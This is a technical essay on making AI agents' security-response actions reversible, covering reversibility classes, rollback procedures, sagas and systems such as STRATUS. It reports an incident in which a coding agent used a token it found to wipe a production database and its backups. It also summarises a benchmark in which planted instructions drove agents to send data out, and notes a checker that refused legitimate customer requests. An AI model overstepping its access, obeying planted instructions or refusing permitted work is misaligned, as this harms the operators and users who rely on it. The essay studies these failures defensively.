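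Because of the condition about outsiders, an agent can undo its response to a false alarm more completely than a badly timed response to a real attack. If Maria was only travelling, there was no attacker to notice that her account was suspended. If a thief was in the account, the suspension has warned the thief, and restoring access doesn't change that.

The classification schemes disagree about disclosure. Zhai and colleagues use four classes and treat a sent email as compensable, because the sender can follow it with a correction. Waghmare and Sufi rate deliberately sending content to outsiders as R4, even if the sender can later delete the message. The stricter rule seems right for an agent that handles stolen passwords or customer records, since a correction doesn't make the recipient forget them.

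Applied literally, the suggested policy would stop most autonomous containment. Isolating a laptop changes availability and suspending an account changes access, so both are R3 and the agent would have to ask for approval every time. Yet the comparison of losses favoured isolating a laptop when the chance of attack was 4%. The results conflict because the classes are based only on how hard an action is to undo, not on the damage an attacker does while the agent waits. Waghmare and Sufi say that reversibility does not replace severity or authorisation, and acknowledge that R3 combines actions that need a human to recover with actions placed there by category.

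An organisation can give an action a lower class in its own environment if it records the reason, unless the action discloses information. Isolation that lifts automatically after an hour is a good candidate for a lower class, because nobody has to be available to lift it.

### How well the labels hold up

Waghmare and Sufi applied their classes to 536 tools on 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting AI models to software. They put 333 tools (62.1%) in R0, 31 in R1, 18 in R2, 39 in R3 and 115 (21.5%) in R4. So more than half of the tools that change anything were in R4, the most irreversible class. This is partly due to cautious labeling, because each label covers the broadest thing a tool can do. The labels are also drafts that Waghmare and Sufi wrote with AI assistance, and many of the tools have little to do with security.

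A review of 150 of these tools suggests that the draft labels are least settled in the middle classes. Sufi rated 148 and left two unrated for lack of evidence. Seventy-five ratings matched the draft labels, 67 were higher and six were lower. Most labels at the extremes held, with 28 of 34 tools staying in R0 and 30 of 34 in R4. But only one of the 31 tools in R1, the class that lets an agent make changes and report afterwards, stayed there. Fifteen moved to R2, ten to R3 and five to R4.

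The review was not independent, because Sufi is one of the two authors and approved AI-proposed ratings in batches for 139 of the tools. The authors therefore don't treat the 50.7% match as a measure of accuracy. They attribute the differences partly to assumptions about who might have seen a change and who could reverse it, which depend on the organisation and can't be found in a tool's description. A company should expect to do its own labelling and to check most carefully anything it wants to call restorable.

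The authors also replayed 2,158 recorded agent runs to see where different rules would have paused the agent for approval. The runs came from two public benchmarks, one of which plants hostile instructions in material the agent reads. All used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. The planted attack succeeded in 47 runs, and the authors could trace 29 of those successes to a particular action.

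Their guard adds a rule about the session to the five classes. Once the agent has read data, any action that could send data out becomes R4 unless every destination is on an approved list. The results were:

| Rule | Attack actions paused, of 29 | Approval requests in 1,209 harmless runs |
|---|---|---|
| Ask only for high-severity actions | 9 | 1,087 |
| Ask for writes but not reads | 18 | 1,895 |
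| Session guard | 29 | 1,904 |

Compared with the read/write rule, the guard caught 11 more attack actions for nine more requests. All 11 depend on treating web retrieval as a way to send data out, which it can be, because an agent can put stolen text in the address it requests. Treating web retrieval as ordinary reading brought the count back down to 18. A read/write rule that also counted web retrieval as sending data out might have done about as well, so the replay is better evidence for watching outgoing requests than for having five classes.

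The number of requests is also high in absolute terms. The guard would have asked for approval on about 22% of the agent's actions in harmless runs, and it would have interrupted all but 119 of the 770 harmless runs that originally succeeded. The authors had hoped that the guard would reduce requests, but they report that it did not. They also stress that a replay can't show what an agent would have done after a refusal, whether people would have approved sensibly, or how much harm the guard would prevent in real use.

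### Scoring the way back

Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, calculate a reversibility score from 0 to 1 instead of assigning a class. For each tool, an expert writes down which other tool reverses it, under what conditions and with what loss. Before the agent acts, the software looks for a sequence of tools that would reverse the proposed change and scores each step:

- An exact reversal scores *w*, the expert's confidence in it, which is at most 1.
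- A reversal that works only under some condition scores *w* if the condition holds now, and 0 otherwise.
- A compensation scores *w* × (1 − loss), where the loss is a fraction that the expert sets.
- An action that uses something up for good, or has an outside effect, scores 0.

A sequence gets the score of its lowest-scoring step, and the software rejects any sequence below 0.80. Suppose an agent proposes to block an address and end Maria's sessions. The block can be reversed exactly, so it scores 1. Ending the sessions may lose some unsaved work, so the expert gives its compensation a confidence of 0.95 and a loss of 0.1, for a score of 0.855. The pair therefore passes. If the agent adds an email to a customer about the incident, the sequence's score drops to 0 and the software rejects it.

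Kang and colleagues tested this on simulated customer service for an airline, a retailer and a telecom company, using six AI models. The average task score improved in eight of the 18 combinations of model and company. On the airline tasks, four models gained between 0.11 and 0.18 points, but the other two, which were the strongest on those tasks, did worse with the check. In retail, the software often refused returns and exchanges that customers may legitimately have wanted. A response agent could fail in the same way by refusing a necessary but irreversible repair while the attacker continues.

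The airline gains may also have little to do with the score, because a rule that refused more often might have helped just as much. In a separate test with one model, Kang and colleagues removed every kind of reversal except exact ones. The airline had no exact reversals, so the software refused nearly every change. That version gained 0.087 points, compared with 0.080 for the full method.

POLAR's main advantage over a fixed label is that it checks whether the conditions for an undo hold at that moment. It also gives the reviewer a proposed undo plan to inspect. But the software never tests the plan, and it may approve a harmful action if the expert forgot to record an irreversible effect. Its results also depend a good deal on the threshold. In one set of logged airline decisions, 37% had at least one option that scored 0.80 or more, but only 18% had one that scored 0.85 or more. For a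 short list of response actions, the five classes are probably easier to check, because reviewers can more usefully argue about who can restore an account than about whether a loss is 0.10 or 0.15. Waghmare and Sufi note that an organisation could combine the two methods, though nobody has tested the combination.

### When the same command changes class

Stopping a cloud server usually interrupts its work only until someone starts it again. But some servers keep data on temporary storage attached to the physical machine, and AWS erases that storage when the server stops. The same command is therefore R3 on one server and R4 on another. The effect of Microsoft's command for containing a device also depends on the target. On an office computer it affects little else, but on the router that connects the office to the internet, it could cut off everyone there.

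A command's class also depends on its arguments, the details passed along with it. AWS's containment scripts have a dry-run setting that reports what they would change without changing it, so one argument moves a script from R0 to R3. Other cases are easier to miss. A database query that begins with SELECT normally only reads, but it can call a function that writes. During the review of 150 tools, the AI proposed R0 for a browser search tool and overlooked an option that saves the results to a file. Waghmare and Sufi therefore lower a class only when the arguments match a narrow form known to be safe. If an argument is missing or unfamiliar, the tool keeps its original class.

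An action's effect can also depend on how many similar actions came before it. Microsoft recommends containing no more than 100 devices at a time, because more could slow the machines that enforce the blocks. The 101st containment could therefore affect the rest of the network, even though it uses the same command on the same kind of target as the first.

The later an action is undone, the less the undo usually restores. Windows Central's *Microsoft's Exchange Online quarantines legitimate emails mistakenly flagged as phishing* explains that in February 2026 Microsoft's email service began quarantining legitimate messages because it had wrongly marked the web addresses in them as phishing. According to a copy of Microsoft's notice in Hiroshima University's *M365 Service Status* (2026), the problem began on 5 February, and by 13 February the service had been restored and the held messages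 delivered. Releasing an email after five minutes restores nearly everything, but after a week the meeting it announced may be over.

An agent can restore a file it changed to its exact earlier state if nobody else has touched the file since. If a colleague has edited it, restoring the old copy can erase those edits, as Waghmare and Sufi's recovery experiments confirm. Saved copies may also expire. An agent therefore needs to check an action's reversibility class just before it acts and again before it undoes anything, because an action that was restorable at 2:10 a.m. may not be by the time Maria's colleagues start work.

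## Building a rollback for a single action

Most of the work of undoing an action comes before the action, because the agent must first record the state it will change. For example, an agent that suspends a user's account can fully restore it only if it recorded beforehand which groups the user belonged to and whether the account was active.

Brown and Patterson (2003), in *Undo for Operators*, built an early undo system for people who run email servers. An operator who had made a mistake could return the server to an earlier state, repair it, and then replay the mail and mailbox changes that had come in since. Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *GoEx*, applied undo to AI agents. They argued that people usually find it easier to judge an action's result than a proposed action, partly because generated code is hard to read. So they let the agent act, and a person then checks the result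 and undoes the action if the result is wrong. When an action can't be undone, they limit the possible damage, for example by letting an agent read email but not send it.

They concede that checking afterwards isn't always better. For a response action, checking afterwards works only partly. An analyst can see at a glance that Maria's account is suspended, but has to go through the same evidence as before to decide whether it should be.

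Few research systems have an undo. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) classifies 435 works on agents that keep information from one task to the next. Of these, 269 address retrieving stored information, but only 27 offer any rollback mechanism. Some of those 27 only revert the agent's own memory, so even fewer can undo effects outside the agent, which is what incident response needs. The survey covers research on persistent agents, so it is weak evidence about commercial security tools.

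### The procedure, with an account as the example

The pseudocode below suspends an account, takes it out of sensitive groups and ends its sessions.

```
suspend(account, incident):

  # Record the prior state
  before = read: enabled or disabled, groups, sessions, devices

  # Confirm that the record is complete
  if a field is missing or a list is cut short:
      ask a human and stop

  # Store it out of reach
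  save before where the agent can add records
      but neither agent nor account can edit or delete them
  if the saved copy does not match: ask a human and stop

  # Log the intended change
  log incident, account, planned steps, status PENDING

  # Act
  disable the account
  remove it from sensitive groups; log each removal
  revoke its refresh tokens; end application sessions

  # Check by an independent signal
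  try a login from another system
  read the applications' own logs, now and after an hour
  if access continues or a step failed:
      keep the restrictions and call a human

  # Keep or undo
  if the incident is real: keep
  if it was a false alarm: undo(account, incident)

undo(account, incident):
  if another case or decision requires the suspension: stop
  for each group the agent removed:
      add the account back if its owner still needs the group
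  if before says "enabled": enable the account
  tell the owner to log in again
  check the result and log it
```

The record has to include whether the account was enabled, because the undo could otherwise reactivate an account that the company had closed the week before. The completeness check catches partial readings. Directories, the databases of accounts and groups, often return long lists a page at a time, so an agent that reads only the first page might save 100 of Maria's 130 groups. An existing backup won't necessarily restore what the record is missing. Microsoft's directory backup can restore an account's enabled setting but can't reverse a change of manager or of a group's owner, and Microsoft warns that recovery "doesn't imply full object rollback".

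If the record is incomplete, Waghmare and Sufi want the action to lose any lower reversibility class that depended on that record. Stopping altogether may be too strict while a thief is active. An agent that can't read Maria's groups can leave them alone and still disable the account, since re-enabling it requires only one recorded setting.

A deletion in April 2026 shows why an agent must not be able to delete the saved state, and why a safeguard has to cover every interface that accepts the agent's credentials. An AI coding agent wiped the production database of PocketOS, a startup. According to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*, the backups were on the same storage volume as the live data, so one call removed both. The agent had found a long-lived access token on disk and used it on an old interface at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway.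 Abdelwahab explains on Railway's blog that this interface deleted volumes immediately, while customers who deleted a volume through the dashboard had 48 hours to undo it. Railway recovered the data and, according to its *Undoable volume deletes* (2026), extended the 48-hour window to the interface the agent had used.

Microsoft's directory backup meets the storage requirement because no user or application, even with the highest administrator rights, can switch off, change or delete the backups. But Microsoft makes only one backup a day and keeps it for up to five days. If Maria joined a project group at nine in the morning, last night's backup won't include that membership, so the agent still needs its own record from just before the suspension.

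Logging the plan before acting helps if the agent crashes halfway. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026), a design for recovering from failed agent actions, marks each tool call as pending before running it. After a crash, responders can look up the pending entries and check what actually happened. RAC then looks for a compensating action for each call and, if it finds none, assumes the call had no side effects. This step is less suitable for incident response, where it is safer to treat an unfamiliar tool as irreversible, as the reversibility classes do.

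### Checking that the thief is out

The thief may still have access after a call to disable the account succeeds. Logging in gives the thief's software two tokens. The access token opens the mailbox for a limited time without asking for the password again, and the refresh token obtains new access tokens. CISA's *Revoke Microsoft 365 Refresh Tokens* (2025) explains that responders can revoke the refresh token but must wait for the access token to expire, which takes an hour by default. That is longer than the average breakout time of 29 minutes that CrowdStrike reported.

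Microsoft can cut the delay to almost nothing in applications that support continuous access evaluation. Other applications issue their own session tokens, which Microsoft's login service can't directly revoke, so the agent needs evidence from outside that service. A failed test login shows only that new logins don't work, while the mail server's log shows whether an old session is still reading messages. The log may also show that Maria's mail is still going to the outside address, since suspending a login doesn't necessarily switch off a forwarding rule. A log with no activity is weaker evidence, because the thief may be doing nothing for the moment.

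Suppose the agent disables the account but fails to revoke the tokens. Patil and colleagues suggest that users may want a task to be atomic, meaning that either every step succeeds or the system returns to where it started. That rule works well for moving money between bank accounts but badly for containment, because re-enabling the account would let the thief log in again. The agent should keep the account disabled, retry revoking the tokens and call someone.

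After a real undo, the agent also has to remember why its action was reversed. Otherwise it may find the same odd login five minutes later and suspend Maria's account again. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores the agent's working context and environment but carries over information from earlier attempts.

### Four ways to undo an action

| Design | What happens on undo | Suits | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
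| Snapshot | The system returns to a saved copy | Widespread changes that are hard to list | Loses later work |
| Inverse command | A second command reverses the first | A single setting, such as enabled or disabled | May leave something behind |
| Compensation | A new action offsets the effect | Effects that other people or programs have already seen | Isn't an exact return |
| Expiry | The change ends by itself unless someone renews it | Temporary restrictions | Can readmit an attacker |

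A snapshot is most useful when nobody can list everything that went wrong, because restoring it requires no understanding of the individual changes, but it is poorly suited to releasing one account. Microsoft's service can take up to an hour to load the data for its first comparison of a directory with a backup, even in a small organisation. It runs only one comparison or recovery job at a time, and recovering 500,000 changes can take up to 30 hours. A full recovery also moves accounts created since the backup into a recycle bin, so a new employee could lose access on the first day because of an unrelated incident. Administrators can avoid this by reading the comparison first and restoring only selected objects.

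Databases offer a neater way to undo a change, the transaction, which holds the change open until someone commits it or rolls it back. Patil and colleagues include this as one of two options in their system. A transaction guarantees that the change can be undone, but it slows the database down, and other users may have to wait for the agent's transaction to finish. On a busy payment system, that wait would be a serious problem if a reviewer took 20 minutes to answer.

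Patil and colleagues' other option is an inverse command written by the language model. The software tries the command and its inverse on a small test database in a container, then records in a table whether the inverse worked, on the theory that the model can then be wrong at most once about each. They acknowledge that this gives no guarantee, and even one mistake is too many if the command shuts down a payment server. Developers can fill in the table themselves, which seems the better choice for the dozen or so actions a response agent needs.

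The right inverse of an action can be hard to identify. If an agent deletes Maria's account, the rollback should restore that account rather than create a new one called Maria, because many systems attach permissions to an account's hidden identifier instead of its name. Microsoft Tech Community describes a 30-day recycle bin from which a deleted user can be restored with the original identifiers. An agent that has the choice should disable an account instead of deleting it.

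Compensation is the only option when the exact earlier state can't be restored, as with the sessions that the agent ended. Many rollbacks combine compensation with one of the other methods. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) defines rollback as returning to a checkpoint and compensating for any outside effects that have already happened. It rates rollback as the most demanding of its six controls because every tool that can change something has to supply its own compensation.

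Delaying an outside effect can make compensation unnecessary. When Brown and Patterson's email system couldn't deliver a message, it immediately told the sender that it would keep trying, but typically held back the final rejection for four hours. If the operator fixed a faulty setting in that time, the message went through and the sender had no reason to react to a failure. A response agent could similarly delay telling a customer about a suspected breach, if the customer doesn't need the warning sooner.

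### Containment that expires

Network engineers already use changes that expire. An engineer can provisionally apply a new configuration to a Juniper network device, which restores the old one after ten minutes unless someone confirms the change. Juniper's *Commit the Candidate Configuration Only After Confirmation Using NETCONF* recommends this in case a mistake locks the engineer out. Microsoft's time-limited isolation of workstations is similar. The timer should run on the equipment that enforces the restriction, so that the restriction is still lifted if the agent has crashed or can no longer reach the laptop it isolated.

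Expiry helps after a false alarm, but after a real attack it can let the attacker back in. If Maria's suspension ends at 3:20 a.m. and nobody has looked at the case, the thief can be back in her mailbox a minute later, and a thief who knows how long the timer runs only has to wait.

Containment may also end early. The internet standard for provisional changes, reproduced in RFC Editor's *RFC Errata* (2013), requires a device to restore the old configuration after a reboot, and also when the session that made the change ends, unless the change is marked as persistent. These rules make sense for an engineer whose connection has dropped, but during an attack they would let an intruder lift a block by ending the agent's session or restarting the firewall. An agent should mark its blocks as persistent, and someone should check what a reboot does to them.

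Postponing the deadline answers part of the objection. Juniper's devices let a program do this any number of times, and the agent can use the same break-even comparison as before to decide whether to do it. For the laptop in the earlier example, another hour of isolation costs $100. If releasing the laptop would still risk $5,000 of damage, postponing makes sense when the probability of an attack is above 100 / 5,100, or about 2%. For the payment server, another hour costs $40,000 and the damage at risk is $50,000, so the threshold is about 44%. Neither calculation includes the chance that the undo fails, because after a false alarm the company will have to undo the action eventually.

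So the laptop should normally stay isolated until new evidence almost clears it, while the payment server should be unblocked unless evidence of an attack is fairly strong. An organisation can set its defaults so that an ordinary laptop's isolation renews until someone lifts it, and a block on the payment server lapses unless the agent finds new evidence. An administrator's account probably shouldn't be restored on a timer at all, because a thief could do a lot of damage with it and a colleague can usually cover the work.

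New evidence can be hard to get, because containment stops much of the behaviour that raised the alarm. An isolated laptop sends no suspicious traffic even if it has malicious software on it, so an agent that took an hour without such traffic to mean a laptop was clean would release nearly every one it isolated. The agent needs evidence that containment doesn't suppress, such as a scan of the laptop's disk, failed attempts to log in to a suspended account, or signs of the same attacker elsewhere.

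Expiry also doesn't have to restore full access. When Maria's suspension ends, the login service could require a new password and a confirmation on her phone. She would be back at work in a few minutes, and the stolen password would be useless. This fails if the thief has added another phone to the account, so the agent should accept only a device that Maria registered before the suspicious login. The timer should also alert a human well before it runs out, since a reviewer who learns of the case at 3:19 a.m. would have only a minute to act.

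### When someone has changed things since

Any of these designs can go wrong if other people keep working after the agent acts. Waghmare and Sufi tested three ways of undoing an agent's edit to a text file. They used four versions of the file, which differed in character set and line endings, and four situations, for a total of 48 observations. All four versions gave the same result in every situation:

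| Situation | Restore regardless | Restore only if unchanged | Three-way merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody edits the file afterwards | Original returns | Original returns | Original returns |
| A colleague edits another paragraph | Colleague's work lost | Undo postponed, work kept | Agent's edit removed, work kept |
| A colleague edits the same line | Colleague's work lost | Undo postponed, work kept | Undo postponed, work kept |
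| No saved copy is available | Agent's edit blocked | Agent's edit blocked | Agent's edit blocked |

Restoring the original file regardless of later edits destroyed the colleague's work in all eight observations where the colleague had made one. Restoring the file only if it hadn't changed since the agent's edit destroyed nothing, but left the agent's mistake in place all eight times. The three-way merge compares the original, the agent's version and the current file to determine who changed what. It removed the agent's edit and kept the colleague's in four of the eight, and postponed the undo in the other four, where both had changed the same line.

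The experiment used four nearly identical files, so it shows what each policy does but not how often the problem arises. The colleague's edits all came after the agent's, and Waghmare and Sufi didn't test what happens if someone saves the file during the undo. A merge seems best for ordinary text. For a firewall's configuration, it is safer to restore the file only if it hasn't changed since the agent's edit, because two edits on different lines can merge without conflict and still produce rules that nobody intended.

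A second set of experiments used Git, which tracks versions of files, and SQLite, a small database program. Undoing an ordinary Git commit, a saved set of changes, worked as expected. But if a merge was still pending when the agent committed, the undo restored the files but lost the markers that recorded the merge. If a colleague had committed after the agent did, going back one commit removed the colleague's commit from the branch and left the agent's. Checking that the latest commit was still the agent's prevented this.

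The SQLite results show that an undo can restore a database to its exact original state and still do harm. The agent created a table, someone else added a row to it, and the undo deleted the table along with the new row. Testing an undo therefore requires checking both that the agent's change is gone and that everyone else's changes are still there.

Waghmare and Sufi had more success with a conditional reversal, which puts an old value back only if the current value is still the one the agent wrote. It restored the right row even after someone had edited a different one. When someone had edited the same row, it kept the newer value.

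The same approach works for most of Maria's groups. If she moves to another team while her account is suspended, restoring the saved list would remove her new groups and return her old ones. Adding back only the groups that the agent removed at least keeps the new ones. But if her manager decides during the suspension that she should leave the payroll group, the manager will find nothing to change, because the agent has already removed her. A conditional reversal would then put her back in, since her membership is still as the agent left it. Similarly, it can re-enable her account even though a second investigator wanted it disabled and found that it already was. The undo in the pseudocode therefore looks for other cases and decisions before it changes anything.

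Catching such decisions requires a log of what people asked for as well as what changed. Brown and Patterson built their undo system around this kind of log. Software in front of the mail server recorded each request, such as delivering or deleting a message, before the server could mishandle it. After an operator had rewound and repaired the server, the system carried out the requests again, so mail that a faulty filter had discarded could then be delivered. If a message that a user had already read came out differently, the system put a note in the mailbox to explain.

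Rewinding took almost ten minutes in a test with half an hour of peak traffic for 10,000 simulated users. The storage system's own restore command took eight seconds, but nobody could reverse a rewind done that way. Replay ran only about 1.3 times as fast as the requests had originally arrived, so catching up would have taken more than 20 minutes. The log grew by a modest 0.45 gigabytes a day per 1,000 users. Brown and Patterson had to define 13 types of request for email, and another service would need its own set.

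A log from a security incident would contain the thief's requests too, so replaying everything that came through Maria's account would set up the forwarding rule again. Brown and Patterson let the operator edit the log before replaying it, but someone would first have to work out which requests were Maria's.

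## Rolling back a repair that takes many steps

Most repairs take more than one action, and undoing a series is harder than undoing a single action. Later steps often depend on earlier ones, so the agent has to undo the later ones first. Other people and programs keep using the system between steps and may already rely on a half-finished change. A single irreversible step may also prevent the agent from restoring the original state, even if every other step can be undone.

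Small failure rates also add up. If each of ten undo steps works 99% of the time, independently of the others, all ten work about 90% of the time (0.99¹⁰). Suppose the payment server from the earlier example needs ten such steps, and a failure in any of them costs the company $1 million. The expected loss from a failed undo rises from $20,000 to about $96,000, and the break-even probability from 67% to about 78%.

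Rollback is much more reliable if the agent can safely repeat an undo step. If each attempt fails 1% of the time, one independent retry cuts a step's failure rate to 1 in 10,000, and a ten-step rollback succeeds about 99.9% of the time. But real failures are often linked. If the agent's login has expired, all ten steps may fail together, and retrying won't help.

### Sagas

The usual way to organise the undoing of a multi-step repair is the saga, which database researchers Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem introduced in 1987. An ordinary database transaction can lock other users out of the data until it finishes, which is impractical for a job that takes hours or runs across several companies' systems. A saga splits the job into steps that take effect immediately and pairs each with a compensating step that offsets it.

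Chang and Geng (2025), in *SagaLLM*, adapt the saga to AI agents. They write the steps as T₁, T₂ and so on, and the compensating steps as C₁, C₂ and so on. If the fourth step fails, the saga runs

T₁, T₂, T₃, C₃, C₂, C₁.

The failed step gets no compensation because each step is supposed to take effect completely or not at all. An agent should check that the failed step changed nothing, since a step that returns an error may have taken partial effect.

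The drawback of a saga is that everyone else can see the unfinished job. In Chang and Geng's main example, an agent books flights, hotels and a train. If the train booking fails, the agent cancels the hotel and the flight, but the airline may charge a fee, leaving the traveller with less money than before the booking.

### Replacing a leaked password

Suppose an attacker has the password that three services (orders, billing and reporting) use to reach a company's database. The agent plans this repair:

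| Step | Change | Compensation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Add a new password and leave the old one working | Delete the new password |
| 2 | Give orders the new password | Give orders the old one again |
| 3 | Give billing the new password | Give billing the old one again |
| 4 | Give reporting the new password | Give reporting the old one again |
| 5 | Revoke the old password | None that is safe |
| 6 | Restart the three services | Restart them with their earlier settings |

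Some databases accept two passwords for one account during a changeover. With others, the agent can create a second account.

Suppose the billing service rejects its new settings at step 3. The agent switches the orders service back to the old password, then deletes the new one. Deleting the new password first would have left the orders service with a password that no longer worked, which is why a saga runs its compensations in reverse order.

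All three services now work as they did before, but the attacker's copy of the password works again too. It would probably be better to leave the orders service on the new password, keep both passwords valid for now, and repair the billing service.

Suppose steps 1 to 5 succeed, but reporting fails when it restarts because the agent saved an incomplete copy of the new password. If the agent made the database accept the old password again, reporting would probably recover with its old settings, but the attacker would also get back in. Backward recovery therefore ends at step 5. After that, the agent can only repair forward, by correcting reporting's settings and restarting it until it works, or leave it offline and call someone.

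This failure also shows that the plan's steps are in the wrong order. The restart is the first real test of the new password, but it comes after the agent revokes the old one, which is the only step it can't safely undo. If the agent had restarted the services first, it would have found the fault while it could still go back. The agent should also search the database's login records for other programs that use the old password, such as a monthly job that nobody listed.

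The agent should take irreversible steps as late as possible, after every check that might give it a reason to roll back. Any step that has to come after them should be safe to repeat until it works. For example, revoking a password often doesn't end the attacker's open connections, so the agent still has to close them afterward.

But the attacker can use the old password in the meantime, and CrowdStrike saw one intruder start copying data within four minutes. The agent can reduce this risk by starting with containment that is easy to reverse, such as letting the database accept connections only from the three services' own machines. That won't help if the attacker already controls one of those machines. Revoking the password immediately may then be the better choice, if the likely theft would do more harm than breaking the three services.

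Colleagues may also change the system during the repair. If the billing team releases a version that reads its password from a different file, restoring the old file does nothing. Before each compensation, the agent should check that the state is still as it left it, as it would for a single undo.

### How STRATUS undoes a failed repair

Ding and colleagues found that researchers often describe rollback mechanisms for agents but almost never measure how well they work. *STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) does measure how well rollback works in a system that repairs cloud services without human approval.

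STRATUS works on Kubernetes, software that runs programs across many machines in small units called pods. Engineers give Kubernetes a description of what should be running, and it keeps adjusting the system to match. An agent can therefore reverse many changes easily by resubmitting the earlier description.

The system has four agents. The detection agent looks for failures, and the diagnosis agent works out where they are and what caused them. Neither can change anything. The mitigation agent plans and carries out a repair, and the undo agent reverses it if it goes badly. A fixed program, rather than a language model, decides which agent runs next.

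Before each change, STRATUS records the action and the affected object's earlier state on a stack, a list that the undo agent reads from newest to oldest. If the mitigation agent deletes a pod and then changes one service's settings twice, the undo agent reverses the second settings change, then the first, then restores the pod. Chen, Pan and colleagues call this agent "arguably not intelligent" because it follows the list mechanically, and they are exploring a version in which a language model chooses what to undo. The mechanical version seems better for incident response because an undo that always does the same thing is easier to test.

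To decide whether to keep a repair, STRATUS calculates a severity score, μ:

μ = *w*₁ × alerts + *w*₂ × missed service targets + *w*₃ × unhealthy machines.

The weights are positive numbers, and a complete outage counts as infinite. The mitigation agent works in batches of at most 20 commands. If μ is no higher after a batch than before it, STRATUS keeps the changes. Otherwise it undoes the whole batch.

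In one of the paper's illustrations, a service starts at a severity of 15. The agent shuts down every copy of the service, installs a faulty version and starts the copies again. Severity rises to 24 and then 30, so STRATUS undoes the batch and severity returns to 15. In another, the new version is good. Severity rises to 22 during the change but ends at 11, and STRATUS keeps the new version.

Chen, Pan and colleagues prove that no batch can leave severity higher than it was when the agents detected the failure. This is because STRATUS keeps a batch only if it has not raised severity, and undoing any other batch returns the system to its earlier state. But the guarantee applies only between batches, so customers would still notice the minutes when every copy of the service was shut down.

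"No worse" is also a weak standard. STRATUS keeps a change that achieves nothing, as long as it does no measured harm. Because the score is a sum, an improvement in one part can offset damage in another. With equal weights, a batch that clears two alerts and breaks one healthy machine counts as an improvement.

### What the guarantee assumes

The proof requires that only one agent can change the system at a time. STRATUS enforces this with a lock, so its mitigation and undo agents never work at the same time. But the lock doesn't stop a human engineer, an automatic scaling program or an attacker from making changes. If an engineer corrects a setting during a batch, STRATUS may attribute the improvement to its own useless change, or undo the batch and erase her correction.

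The undo must also restore the earlier state exactly. STRATUS rejects any action that has no undo, and makes some destructive actions recoverable, for example by moving a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it. It also blocks commands that its checks can't easily inspect, such as several commands joined together. But Chen, Pan and colleagues acknowledge that a perfect undo is still difficult for data inside applications and for effects on outside systems. If a batch contained 20 changes and each undo worked 99% of the time, the whole batch would be fully undone only about 82% of the time.

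The 20-command cap limits how long a batch can hold the lock and how complicated the batch can get. The proof would work with a different cap, and Chen, Pan and colleagues chose 20 mainly for performance. Across all the AIOpsLab tasks they tried, the success rate rose from 0% with a limit of three steps to about 54% with a limit of ten, and levelled off after 15. An organisation that runs an agent on payment systems might reasonably accept a lower success rate in exchange for smaller batches.

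### How much the undo helped

Chen, Pan and colleagues tested STRATUS on two benchmarks, AIOpsLab and ITBench, which create faults in working copies of cloud applications and ask an agent to fix them. They also tested a version that could retry but not undo, so each new attempt began from whatever the last one had left behind. Another version had only one attempt. All the results below use GPT-4o, a model from 2024:

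| Version | AIOpsLab (13 repairs) | ITBench (18 repairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Full STRATUS | 69.2% | 50.0% |
| Retries without undo | 23.1% | 50.0% |
| One attempt | 15.4% | 11.1% |
| Best competing agent | 46.2% | 9.2% |

On AIOpsLab, the undo raised the number of successful repairs from three to nine. Without it, each failed attempt tended to leave the system harder to fix. On ITBench, the undo didn't change the success rate. In eight of the ITBench problems, STRATUS could clear the fault by restarting pods, because the software that created the fault didn't recognise the new ones. Chen, Pan and colleagues warn that restarting pods may not work on real faults, such as a wrong setting that survives a restart.

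The test was also small, with only thirteen repairs. Changing only the temperature, which controls the randomness of the model's output, made the AIOpsLab success rate vary from 33% to 69%. Even the lowest rate beat the version without undo, so the benefit is probably real, though its size is uncertain. A newer model would probably get more repairs right the first time and need the undo less often.

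Retrying takes time. STRATUS averaged about 14 minutes per repair on AIOpsLab and 29 minutes on ITBench. The best competing agent averaged four minutes on AIOpsLab. STRATUS retried at least once in more than 80% of the AIOpsLab repairs, and at least five times in more than 30%. That may be acceptable for a broken web service, but it may be too slow for an intrusion, since CrowdStrike reported an average breakout time of 29 minutes.

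### A healthy service can still have an intruder

STRATUS stops work when the original alert has cleared, users' requests succeed and all components look healthy. It needs several signals because a health check alone can miss a fault. In one AIOpsLab problem, a service was running the wrong program, and 115 of 117 test requests failed although every pod looked healthy. After the agent found and replaced the program, all 120 requests in a second test succeeded.

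An attacker can operate without affecting any of the three signals. Someone with the leaked database password can log in normally and copy customer records slowly enough that no service fails. Severity could then be zero both before and after the response, whether or not the response removed the attacker. A "no worse" result on service health is therefore not evidence of containment.

The rule could reverse good containment. Isolating a compromised payment server takes it out of service and may cause orders to fail. Because severity rises, STRATUS would treat the isolation as a failed repair and reconnect the server. An attacker who understood the rule could also cause errors after each containment step to make the agent undo it.

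A security version of the score could also count stolen passwords that still work and compromised machines still on the network. The agent would then get credit for revoking the database password even if reporting went down for an hour. But the score would include only what the investigation had found, so it would miss an undiscovered backdoor. It seems better to use service health to limit how much disruption containment may cause, and to judge containment by separate evidence, such as whether the database now refuses the old password and whether the same attacker appears elsewhere.

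### SagaLLM, Cordon and Planarian

Other researchers have built undo into the software that runs an agent, so that undo can cover many kinds of task. SagaLLM records a compensating action for each step. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) holds changes back until the software has checked the whole task. *Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combines saved copies of the agent's workspace with compensating actions for remote services.

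| Design | What it saves | What it does on rollback | What it can't undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| SagaLLM | Task data, a log of actions and their compensations, and the links between steps | Runs the compensations in reverse | Lasting costs, such as cancellation fees |
| Cordon | Local changes in a separate copy, and outside actions in a queue | Discards the copy and cancels the queue | Anything already sent |
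| Planarian | Files, running programs and compensations for remote changes | Runs the remote compensations in reverse, then restores the local copy | Remote actions with no compensation, which it refuses to start |

Chang and Geng tested SagaLLM on planning puzzles, such as getting guests to a wedding on time, so their results are only weak evidence about live repairs. But they did find a weakness that matters for incident response. In one puzzle, a driver called Pat reached the airport at 12:40, and a traffic alert came in at 1:00. DeepSeek R1, a model from early 2025, then made a new plan in which Pat set off for the airport just after 1:00. An agent that lost track of events like this might plan the rest of a repair as though the old password still worked. SagaLLM guards against this by keeping a log of completed actions outside the model, where later plans can't rewrite it.

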